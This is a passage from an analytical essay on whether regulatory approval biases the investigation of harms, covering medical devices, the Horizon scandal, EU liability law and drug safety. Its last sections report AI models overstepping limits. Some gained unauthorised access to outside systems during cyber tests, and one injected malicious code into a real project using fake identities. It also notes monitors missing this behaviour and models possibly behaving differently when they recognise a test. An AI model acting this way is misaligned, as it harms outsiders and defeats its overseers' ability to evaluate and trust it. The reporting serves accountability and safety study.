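| Surgeon's error | The display was right, but the instrument still damaged the artery | Recorded tip positions, video from the endoscope |
| Poor registration or magnetic interference | The display put the tip in the wrong place | Registration data, status messages, landmark checks |
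| Ordinary software fault | The display put the tip in the wrong place with a particular tool or version | Version history, bench tests with the same tool and version |
| TruSeg error | The tip was in the right place, but the outline of the artery was not | The original scan, processed again with the same version |

TruDi's green crosshairs turn yellow when it detects weak interference from metal, and the instrument disappears from some views when the interference is stronger. A video that showed green crosshairs throughout would be evidence against interference as an explanation, at least interference of a kind that TruDi can detect.

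Investigators would also need to know whether Dean used TruSeg or TruPath in these operations, which Reuters did not report. The manual lists loading a scan with segmentation separately from ordinary loading, so surgeons could apparently operate without it. If Dean operated without TruSeg, an error in TruSeg could not have caused the strokes, although a fault elsewhere in the updated software still could have.

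Replaying the cases may be difficult. Version 2 did not support archiving patient data, a function Acclarent added in version 3 (Innolitics). The software could save screenshots and video, but only if someone chose to save them. The hospital should still have the CT scan, so experts could outline the carotid artery themselves and compare their outline with TruSeg's. They would need records from the operation itself to reconstruct where the display showed the instrument.

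Two cases cannot show whether the AI functions make surgery more dangerous overall. Dean performed both operations, which might point to a problem with his technique, but a surgeon who uses a device often will also encounter more of its failures. Reuters reported no finding against him.

A better test would compare injury rates per operation with and without the AI functions, on the same software version. If one operation in 1,000 normally causes a serious injury and the AI functions double this rate, researchers would need about 23,500 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to adjust for how difficult each operation was, because surgeons might use TruSeg mainly for complicated anatomy. Testing TruSeg on a few thousand stored scans would be faster, but would not show how often surgeons notice its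 mistakes.

### Whether clearance affected the attribution

In the public record, nobody cites TruDi's clearance as a reason to look elsewhere for the cause. Integra argues that evidence is lacking, and Acclarent says it was only the distributor. The FDA's parent department told Reuters that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product. That is a general defense of the agency's reviews and does not address the strokes.

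Acclarent did not argue in the Texas case that FDA approval made a defect unlikely. The closest it came was its lawyer's offer to give Ralph an affidavit identifying the AI's supplier and providing information about whether the FDA had approved the AI's inclusion. Ralph's lawyer also feared that federal law might block her claim, but that concerns whether a court may hear the claim and has no bearing on what caused her stroke. The appeals court ruled against Ralph on procedural grounds and gave the clearance no weight.

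The public evidence therefore leaves causation unresolved and does not support a finding that approval biased the investigation. The sealed documents could change that. If they showed, for example, that Acclarent closed surgeons' complaints about misplaced instruments without examining the logs because TruDi had passed its 2020 tests, that would be strong evidence of certification anchoring.

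## Laws that give weight to prior approval

Ralph's lawyer feared that federal law might block a claim over TruDi, but it probably wouldn't have, because TruDi had only clearance, not premarket approval. American law bars most lawsuits over the design of devices with premarket approval, however strong the evidence. Such a rule gives weight to approval even if every judge and juror is unbiased.

### Premarket approval and the right to sue

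People injured by a product in the United States usually sue under state law, which federal law can override. This is called preemption. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from setting safety requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The courts therefore had to decide whether a successful lawsuit counts as such a requirement.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law bars state common-law claims challenging the safety or effectiveness of a medical device with premarket approval. In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The label advised against using the catheter in heavily calcified arteries like Riegel's, and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it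 burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery.

The doctor had gone against two instructions, but the design or the label could also have contributed. Because of preemption, no jury considered either, and nobody had to decide whether a better catheter would have survived. Riegel could still claim that Medtronic had broken the FDA's own rules, because a state that enforces those rules adds no requirements of its own. The trial court considered whether Medtronic had departed from federal standards in making the catheter, and ruled for the company.

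The ruling also gave the approval full force even though the doctor had used the catheter outside the conditions on its label. An investigator should give an approval less weight in that situation.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, argued that the FDA is better placed than a jury to judge a design. The agency spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application and weighs the lives a device saves against the deaths it causes. A jury sees only the injured patient, because the patients who benefited "are not represented in court". This is a good argument for letting the FDA decide whether a design is acceptable, but it doesn't help determine whether the design caused a particular injury.

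Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written that even the most thorough review may miss problems and that lawsuits provided a separate layer of protection. She also pointed out that courts had overwhelmingly allowed lawsuits over approved drugs, although the FDA reviews drugs at least as rigorously as devices. She thought a manufacturer should be able to present the approval to a jury as evidence that it took care. Most states already treated compliance with regulations as one factor for the jury to consider.

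Under Ginsburg's approach, a jury could weigh the approval against the other evidence, which is closer to how an investigator should reason. She also noted that the ruling did not settle what happens when evidence of a defect emerges only after approval, which is when the original review is least informative.

### Why most AI devices lack this protection

The Supreme Court had reached a different result for cleared devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), reasoning that clearance is "focused on equivalence, not safety". A cleared device must remain equivalent to its predicate, but the FDA has not required a particular design for safety reasons. A lawsuit over the design therefore does not conflict with any federal requirement, and federal law generally does not preempt it.

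Clearance is far more common than premarket approval. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices of all kinds and gave premarket approval to 32. Nearly all AI devices have also come through clearance, because software that reads scans or measures blood flow usually counts as moderate-risk and its maker can usually find a predicate. *Lohr* therefore matters more than *Riegel* for most patients harmed by medical AI, who can sue over the design, though the manufacturer can offer the clearance as evidence. The mock-jury experiments on AI did not vary whether the AI had been approved, so the effect of that evidence on jurors is unknown.

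This could change if riskier AI systems, such as software that controls an implant, need premarket approval. Whether preemption protected a manufacturer would then depend on the version of its software. A manufacturer must get the FDA's permission before changing an approved device in a way that affects safety, so a company that made such a change without permission would have broken a federal rule and could face a lawsuit for it.

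### The Post Office Horizon case

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The presumption covers computers in general, tested or not. It is best known in connection with Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Horizon was not AI, and no authority had certified it as safe, so the case shows what can happen when people trust a system without any approval.

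Sub-postmasters run local post office branches, mostly as self-employed managers. The Horizon computer system recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the difference was a shortfall. The Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for shortfalls, demanded repayment, and prosecuted many of them. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, and it also operated Horizon, which provided the evidence.

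According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. Some other accounts give 900 as the number of prosecutions, so there may have been fewer convictions. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute on 24 May 2024.

Mayer Brown counts 90 convictions in the preceding 11 years, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. On these figures, convictions rose from about eight a year to more than 50. The rise should have prompted somebody to examine Horizon, because a faulty system would produce the same pattern. Sub-postmasters could also have become more dishonest, or Horizon could have exposed thefts that paper accounts had hidden.

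Computers usually work, but this is less useful in such a case than it sounds. Suppose a network has 10,000 branches, and in one month thefts cause shortfalls in five of them and software errors produce false shortfalls in another five. The software made no such error in 99.95% of branches, yet half of the shortfalls are false. Prosecutors bring cases only where there is a shortfall, so the share of shortfalls that are false matters much more than the system's overall reliability.

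The presumption's role in these convictions is uncertain. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known sub-postmaster's case, civil or criminal, in which anybody quoted it. Lawyers may have taken Horizon's reliability for granted without citing a rule. The presumption could still have mattered, because under it prosecutors did not have to start by proving that Horizon worked.

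In practice, the defendant had to show that the computer system was faulty. Seema Misra, whom the Post Office prosecuted, and Lee Castleton, whom it sued, both tried and failed. Sub-postmasters could see the shortfall on the screen but not the error logs or the records of the same fault in other branches. Being allowed to rebut a presumption gives defendants little protection when the other side holds the evidence they need.

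### Attempts to reform the presumption

England once had the opposite rule, under which section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. Its repeal took effect in 2000, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. The Ministry of Justice warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases down. The concern is fair because so many prosecutions use undisputed phone records, card payments or breath tests.

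The government asked for evidence on reform in January 2025 but had published no outcome by March 2026, when the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish the presumption. Under the amendment, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. An earlier version would have restored section 69. The March version was better because it would have required proof only where there was a real dispute.

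Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that other countries are stricter about digital evidence. According to a letter from the minister, France requires proof that such evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Arbuthnot said that their criminal courts still functioned under these rules.

Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March, after talks in which the minister had seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules. Baroness Kidron called such a change a "quick fix" that would leave the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament). She also asked how defendants could contest a computer's output without access to the system.

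Little seems to have happened since. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for 12 June record no discussion of computer evidence. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect in October and deal largely with other matters, such as sentencing hearings and witness support. The presumption apparently still applied in early December 2026.

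Meanwhile, the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran on floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the program was faulty and that the Post Office seemed to be "carrying on the argument that the computer cannot be wrong". The convicted sub-postmaster has died, and her elderly husband is still waiting for the result.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

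The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes it easier to establish product liability. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

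A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. But the court must presume some of these things if the claimant establishes certain other facts.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
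| An obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. A car driving through a red light on a clear day might count as an obvious malfunction. A missed brain bleed probably wouldn't, because even good software misses some, so the patient would have to rely on disclosure or the difficulty of proof. A claimant needs only enough evidence to make the claim plausible to obtain disclosure, but the court must limit it to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. A sub-postmaster with a similar right could have demanded Horizon's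 error logs.

Under the directive, breaking a safety rule can create a presumption that a product is defective, but following the rules creates no presumption that it is safe. Compliance is only one of the circumstances a court must consider, along with the product's design, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale, and any recall. A product can therefore meet every safety rule and still be defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

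Treating breach and compliance differently makes sense. Breaching a rule against a particular danger is fairly specific evidence if that danger then occurs. Compliance is less informative because the people who wrote the rules may not have anticipated the danger, as with MCAS.

A maker has a defence if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. This would protect a maker that was legally required to include a dangerous feature, but a regulator that approves a design does not usually require anyone to use it. A maker might argue that approval bound it to the approved design, much as the US Supreme Court reasoned in *Riegel*, but this seems weak because the maker chose the design before anyone approved it.

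Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Passing an official test may help the maker, but not much, because the standard is everything that was known, not just what the regulator tested. For software, the relevant period lasts as long as the maker controls the product, for example by supplying updates. The maker also cannot escape liability by proving that a defect arose after sale if its own update, or its failure to supply a necessary one, caused the defect.

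Blaming the operator is also less useful to the maker. If an inattentive driver and a defective driver-assistance system together injure a pedestrian, the driver's fault does not reduce the maker's liability to the pedestrian, although national law may let the maker recover some of the money from the driver. The Benavides verdict, by contrast, made Tesla responsible for 33% of the compensation. If the injured person is the driver, however, a European court may reduce or refuse compensation.

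Some of these ideas had already appeared in EU case law. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even without proof of a fault in that device, according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*. In 2017 the court allowed national courts in vaccine cases to rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions even when there was no scientific consensus.

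Presumptions can also produce mistakes in the other direction. If a doctor's error caused an injury but the software maker has lost its logs, a court might presume a defect that never existed. The maker may be the right party to bear that risk, because it decides which logs to keep, but the judgment would be poor evidence of what caused the injury.

### Protection for privately verified AI

Some American proposals would give legal protection to AI developers that a private verifier has approved. The state would license independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify developers against safety goals that the state sets. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to the policy writer Dean Ball. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

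Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. Private verifiers could hire experts and revise their standards quickly. Because certification would be voluntary, protection from lawsuits would give developers a reason to seek it. Such protection is less of an incentive to seek premarket approval, since makers of high-risk devices have to apply for it anyway.

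A discussion of Ball's proposal on Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, adds that the threat of a lawsuit may do little to make AI companies careful about catastrophes. A catastrophe could bankrupt most of them, and firms tend to ignore risks that would ruin them whatever they did. This is a reason to add other safeguards against catastrophes, but a weak reason to remove liability for smaller harms, which a company could afford to pay for and therefore has an incentive to prevent.

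Critics object most strongly that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. AI Frontiers proposes compulsory insurance instead, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money by underestimating it. A reply on Hyperdimensional counters that insurers cannot price these risks without much more data from real use. But another commenter pointed out that verifiers would lack the same data, which makes it hard to see how they could certify a system as safe.

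Several commenters also doubted that current tests could support a meaningful certificate. Most existing standards only let an auditor check a company's procedures. Good procedures are evidence that a developer took care, which matters in a negligence case, but they are little help in determining whether its system caused a particular harm.

The proposal's main safeguard is that the state could revoke a verifier's licence, which would end the protection for every company that verifier had certified. A defender of the proposal acknowledges that this would have serious consequences for the state, and expects the threat to keep verifiers careful. But because a finding that a certified system had failed badly might expose dozens of other companies to lawsuits, the law could also give officials a new reason to look for the cause elsewhere.

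A milder law could replace full protection, above a certain level of harm, with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Another could make developers retroactively liable for any harm serious enough that they lose their certificate. Either change would let a court examine the worst incidents.

No state is known to have enacted full protection from liability. California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers, failed in 2026. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme that spring. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them. Virginia has ordered a study. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

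### Whether fewer lawsuits mean fewer discoveries

Laws that protect approved products leave technical judgements to people with time and expertise, and let companies know in advance which rules they must meet. But if these laws also prevent lawsuits that would have uncovered faults, they could leave dangerous products in use.

No one seems to have studied this directly, but individual cases show that lawsuits can reveal causes that other inquiries missed. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs' expert recovered crash data that Tesla said it could not find. In 2019, after about 550 sub-postmasters had sued the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. Years of internal investigations and criminal trials had failed to establish this.

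The same cases show that litigation is an unreliable way to find causes. Criminal courts had accepted Horizon's figures for more than a decade, and the Post Office spent over £100 million defending its position, according to Lord Beamish. In the TruDi litigation, a court order keeps important documents secret. Companies that fear lawsuits may also avoid writing down their suspicions about a product. Investigators can work without a lawsuit, as the NTSB did after the Williston crash.

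Preemption therefore probably does the most harm where no independent body investigates, as is usually the case with medical devices. A patient can still sue over a breach of FDA rules, but the evidence is often in the manufacturer's files, which the patient may not be able to see until a court has accepted the claim.

Researchers could use *Riegel* to test whether the loss of lawsuits delays the discovery of design faults. They could measure how long manufacturers took to identify a fault after the first report of a malfunction, and compare devices with premarket approval to cleared devices before and after February 2008. If the delay grew only for devices with premarket approval, the loss of lawsuits would be a plausible cause. The comparison would be difficult, because the FDA approves few such devices each year and some federal courts had barred such lawsuits before 2008.

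## Who investigates: approvers, makers and independent bodies

Most harms never reach a court, so whether anyone finds the cause usually depends on who investigates and what they would lose by finding a fault. The clearest statement of this problem comes from drug safety, where regulators approve drugs before sale and later have to judge whether those drugs caused particular harms.

### The office that approved the drug

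In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller with cardiovascular risks. Daniel Carpenter (2006) argued in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation* that the FDA had an unaddressed conflict of interest. Its Office of New Drugs approved drugs and also had legal authority over them once they were on sale, but it had less reputational reason than any other FDA office to revisit an approval. The FDA's epidemiologists worked in a separate Office of Drug Safety.

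FDA insiders had long described something similar. John Nestor, a medical reviewer, told Congress in 1963 that colleagues met any reappraisal of past decisions with indifference, disapproval or even hostility. David Graham, a drug safety officer, told the Senate after the Vioxx withdrawal that the division that approves a drug "regards it as its own child" and is typically the greatest obstacle to addressing safety problems. In 2006 the GAO, Congress's audit office, strongly criticised how the FDA handled drugs after approval. Carpenter cites the GAO's audit as evidence that the safety office was only a weak consultant to the approving office.

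Carpenter admitted that the effect of reputation is "certainly difficult to prove". Nestor and Graham were both dissenters, so they may remember resistance better than agreement. Graham claimed to have helped get ten drugs off the market in almost 20 years at the agency, according to *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* (2005), so the approving office did not always prevail.

The FDA may also have been slow because it was weak, so its delay alone doesn't show that it was reluctant to act. Once it had approved a drug, its only serious penalty was to suspend the approval, which would also hurt patients. By September 2004, companies had not started 68% of the 1,191 studies they had promised on drugs already on sale. The FDA wanted a warning about cardiovascular risk on the Vioxx label. *Why are there deadly drugs?* (2015) describes how the industry objected, negotiations took more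 than a year, and the information ended up in a less prominent section.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 dealt mainly with the FDA's lack of power. It let the agency order studies and label changes after approval and fine companies that disobeyed. It did not create the independent drug safety board that some critics had proposed. If lack of power had been the whole problem, the act should have largely solved it. Matthew Herder later interviewed 23 officials for a study in *The Milbank Quarterly* (2019) and concluded that the agency's long-established focus on approval still held back its oversight of drugs on sale. Herder called this "institutional incumbency". The interviews suggest that the problem outlasted the reforms, but they can't show that the approving office interpreted evidence of harm differently from anyone else.

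### Cerivastatin and the maker's conflict

A maker has a more obvious conflict of interest, and lawsuits sometimes make its internal files public. In *Potential for Conflict of Interest* (2004), Psaty, Furberg and colleagues used exhibits from a Texas trial to reconstruct what Bayer knew about its cholesterol drug cerivastatin. The FDA approved the drug in June 1997, and Bayer launched it in the United States in early 1998 and withdrew it in August 2001.

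Cerivastatin is a statin. Statins occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can lead to kidney failure and death. Within about 100 days of the drug's launch, Bayer had seven reports of rhabdomyolysis or similar muscle damage. Six came from the United States, and five of those six patients were also taking gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug. If only 1.5% of cerivastatin users took gemfibrozil, the probability that five of the six would be taking it by chance was about 1 in 220 million.

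Bayer could have tested for an interaction between cerivastatin and gemfibrozil within weeks. In a three-day experiment on ten people, outside researchers found that gemfibrozil raised exposure to cerivastatin by an average of 559%. Bayer did not complete an internal report on its own study until April 2001, and it never published the study. The company added milder warnings to the label from July 1998, but did not tell doctors not to combine the drugs until December 1999.

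Cerivastatin was dangerous both alone and in combination with gemfibrozil. The interaction made it possible to see the problem as one of prescribing, which could be remedied by warning doctors not to combine the two drugs, but this explanation was only partly right. In 2000 Bayer's scientists compared cerivastatin with atorvastatin, another statin, among patients taking neither gemfibrozil nor a second statin. Reports of rhabdomyolysis per prescription were 20 times as frequent for cerivastatin (95% confidence interval 11 to 38). The available documents do not show that Bayer passed this analysis to regulators, doctors or patients. In July 2000 the FDA approved a cerivastatin dose of 0.8 mg, twice the previous maximum.

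An investigator who relied on the approval of this higher dose would have relied on a decision apparently made without the most relevant evidence. FDA scientists later counted 31 reported deaths from rhabdomyolysis in 9.8 million cerivastatin prescriptions and 42 in 474 million prescriptions for the other statins, which made the rate for cerivastatin about 36 times as high.

Companies have a reason to be slow to act on such reports, since many are false alarms. Psaty and colleagues accept that reporting biases can make a twofold or threefold difference hard to interpret, but a twentyfold difference is much clearer. They also acknowledge that trial exhibits may give an incomplete picture, that they had no details of the FDA's deliberations, and that the case may not be typical.

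They suggest that both money and developers' emotional investment in a drug can affect a company's judgement. Neither depends on the FDA's approval, so the case is good evidence of a maker's conflict of interest but weak evidence of certification anchoring. They proposed giving decisions about labels, studies and withdrawals to disinterested outsiders. Large clinical trials already have a separate board, rather than the researchers running the trial, apply the criteria for stopping it.

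### Three arrangements

The same choice arises with AI systems. The maker, the approver or a separate body can lead the investigation, and each has different advantages.

| Investigator | Independence | Expertise | Access to data | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Weak, because a fault costs it money | Knows its own system best | Usually the fullest, and it chooses what to share | Can start at once |
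| Approver | Mixed, because a fault may discredit its own decision | Knows the rules and the original tests | Has the approval file and legal powers | Can restrict a product while it investigates |
| Separate body | Strongest, with no product or approval to defend | Often has to borrow it from the maker | Depends on its legal powers and the maker's help | Often takes a year or more |

### Makers as investigators under the EU AI Act

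Article 73 of the EU AI Act makes the maker the first to investigate. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities and investigate them without delay. An incident is serious if the system "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health, or certain other kinds of damage. Suppose a system ranks an emergency call as minor, and the dispatcher follows its ranking and sends the ambulance too late. The fact that a person made the final decision would not by itself exempt the provider from these duties.

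A provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This is a weak point because the provider must provisionally judge the cause before it tells the authority anything. A provider that trusts its own safety tests too much could decide that a link is unlikely and not report. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider also checks its own compliance before sale, so the same company would judge both whether the system was safe and whether it had caused harm.

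The Act contains some protection against this. Until it informs the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule protects aircraft wreckage. Authorities can also demand documents and, under certain conditions, source code. But they can use these powers only once they know an incident happened, so reports from users and victims matter too.

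The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so the duty covers almost no systems yet. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. The duty will not cover cars, which come under vehicle law, and makers of medical devices will report most injuries under the device rules.

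Other governments have also required developers to report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists China, the EU, California and South Korea as the only jurisdictions that required this for general-purpose AI by November 2025. California's law also creates a public hotline, so that the state does not depend entirely on developers to learn of incidents.

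Reports from several sources can fill gaps. In the longer version of their paper (2025), Wei and Heim describe American records of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. An airline that failed to report a collision therefore ran the risk that someone else would report it.

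### Approvers as investigators

An approver can act quickly because it already has the technical file and the power to restrict the product. The FAA acted within days of the first 737 MAX crash, but it relied on the same assumption about pilots that it had accepted when it certified the aircraft. RDW is in a similar position, since it receives Tesla's monthly reports on the system it approved.

An approver's concern for its reputation could affect which incidents it hears about as well as how it interprets them. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes have an incentive not to ask for incident reports that might reflect badly on them. People may also hesitate to report their own mistakes to an agency that can punish them. The FAA dealt with this by having NASA run its confidential reporting scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it can guarantee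 anonymity and offer people who report some protection from liability.

Regulators can reduce the conflict without creating a new agency. They can let the safety office act without the approving office's consent. They can also schedule reviews of approvals, so that an official can reopen one without first suggesting that a colleague made a mistake. When Psaty and colleagues were writing, European regulators reviewed drug approvals every five years, and companies occasionally withdrew a drug to avoid the review.

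Approvers sometimes change their minds. Of 548 new drugs the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 56 later received a prominent safety warning or left the market. This figure can't show whether the FDA was slow to act, because nobody knows how many of the other drugs should have been warned about or withdrawn, or how much sooner an outsider would have acted.

### Separate investigators

The NTSB does not approve the products it investigates, so it has no approval of its own to defend. Wei and Heim attribute much of its success to this separation, its insulation from politics, and its practice of inviting outside parties to take part in investigations. Companies cooperate partly because participation gives them access to information about the accident.

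That practice also has a drawback, because the parties usually include the manufacturer, whose engineers help to interpret the evidence. The NTSB keeps the parties out of the final analysis and can remove one that breaks its rules. It removed Tesla from the Mountain View investigation in April 2018 after the company released information about the crash without its approval. But the NTSB still needs a manufacturer's help with the car's data after removing it from an investigation.

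The NTSB criticised Autopilot's design years before NHTSA secured a recall, but could only recommend changes. It also does not investigate most road crashes.

A body separate from the approver can act quickly. The FDA had licensed a rotavirus vaccine for infants, but it was the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that recommended postponing its use in July 1999, after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants and less than a year after the first case. The manufacturer stopped selling the vaccine, and a large study later confirmed the link. An investigator of AI incidents could also take temporary precautions before a cause is proven.

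Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for separate inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles in order to reduce future risks. They will have legal powers to obtain evidence, but their role will not include establishing blame or liability. This arrangement resembles the NTSB, but the separation is less complete because the transport secretary will appoint the inspectors and is also responsible for authorising the vehicles. The inspectors' independence will depend largely on whether they can publish criticism of an authorisation without the transport secretary's consent.

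In late 2026 the arrangement was untested. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, although it has allowed for earlier pilots of self-driving taxis. By then the inspectors will need staff who can read a driving system's logs, but most people with that skill work for the companies the inspectors will investigate.

### General-purpose AI and its safety reports

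No authority has to approve a general-purpose model before release in the way that RDW approved Tesla's system. Developers instead publish their own safety reports, often called system cards, on the tests they ran and the problems they found. These reports are closer to self-certification than to prior approval. They could still affect attribution if an investigator assumed that the developer's tests had revealed every way the model could behave.

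In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet, although the instructions said there was no connection. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning.

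In September, Anthropic revised this view and disclosed a fourth incident. It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating real systems as simulated, and that the models had been reckless. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. It also acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe.

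Anthropic's first analysis placed most of the responsibility on the test environment, which was the more comfortable explanation for the company. Anthropic blamed the mistake on haste, which is plausible because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. But haste explains only why the analysis was thin, not why it favoured the environment. Nothing in the published account suggests that Anthropic used an earlier safety report to clear the models. The company corrected itself within about six weeks and hired METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate separately.

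Automated investigators can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning. The monitors would have missed the worst of the incidents because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

### Two accounts of one test incident

Another incident allows a comparison between a developer and a government body. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, asked several of them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real, unrelated software project and used false identities to push for the code to be accepted. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

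UK AISI had designed the test it was investigating, so it had its own reason to blame the model, but its *Incident Report* in August also blamed the set-up. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' safety filters, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. Some of the instructions contained errors that made the task appear impossible within the rules. AISI stressed that these errors did not explain everything, because the model sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions.

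The results support blaming both the model and the set-up. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while the six other models did so in one of 79 runs between them (1%). If each model faced roughly the same mix of tasks, the set-up alone can't explain this difference. The set-up still contributed, because no model could have reached an outsider without internet access.

In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on the same day. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) focused on the model and left the security of the test to other work. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the targeted person was real and unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 carried on in all 25 replays with all 16 pieces, even though it usually acknowledged, when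 asked directly, that this would harm a real person. The researchers concluded that the model had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", justifying whatever helped it to complete the task.

When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model carried on in only three of 25 replays. This supports AISI's earlier criticism of its own instructions, although the replays put the instruction in a summary of earlier work rather than in the original task. The instruction did not always work, which is also worrying. Investigators of a plane crash can't rerun the flight with one thing changed, so replays could become one of the main advantages of investigating AI systems.

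Anthropic's position also changed. In an August statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company stressed the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) still described the open internet connection and the disabled safeguards, but it openly criticised the model. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). A developer's criticism of its own model deserves more weight than its defence, because the developer has less reason to publish untrue criticism.

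Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better in later tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggested that improved training might have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the tests and behaved cautiously for that reason. Anthropic's explanation is more flattering to its products, though it may still be right. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

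AISI also had less information than Anthropic. It suspected that training had rewarded completing tasks at the expense of sound reasoning, but it called its evidence "relatively indirect" because it lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had those details, and it found no single root cause when it looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the earlier incidents. An outside investigator can't easily check such a conclusion without the same access.

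The two analyses were also not fully independent, since the teams shared findings and relied on many of the same records. Their agreement that the model was partly at fault is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for a separate review.

### Evaluators inside the companies

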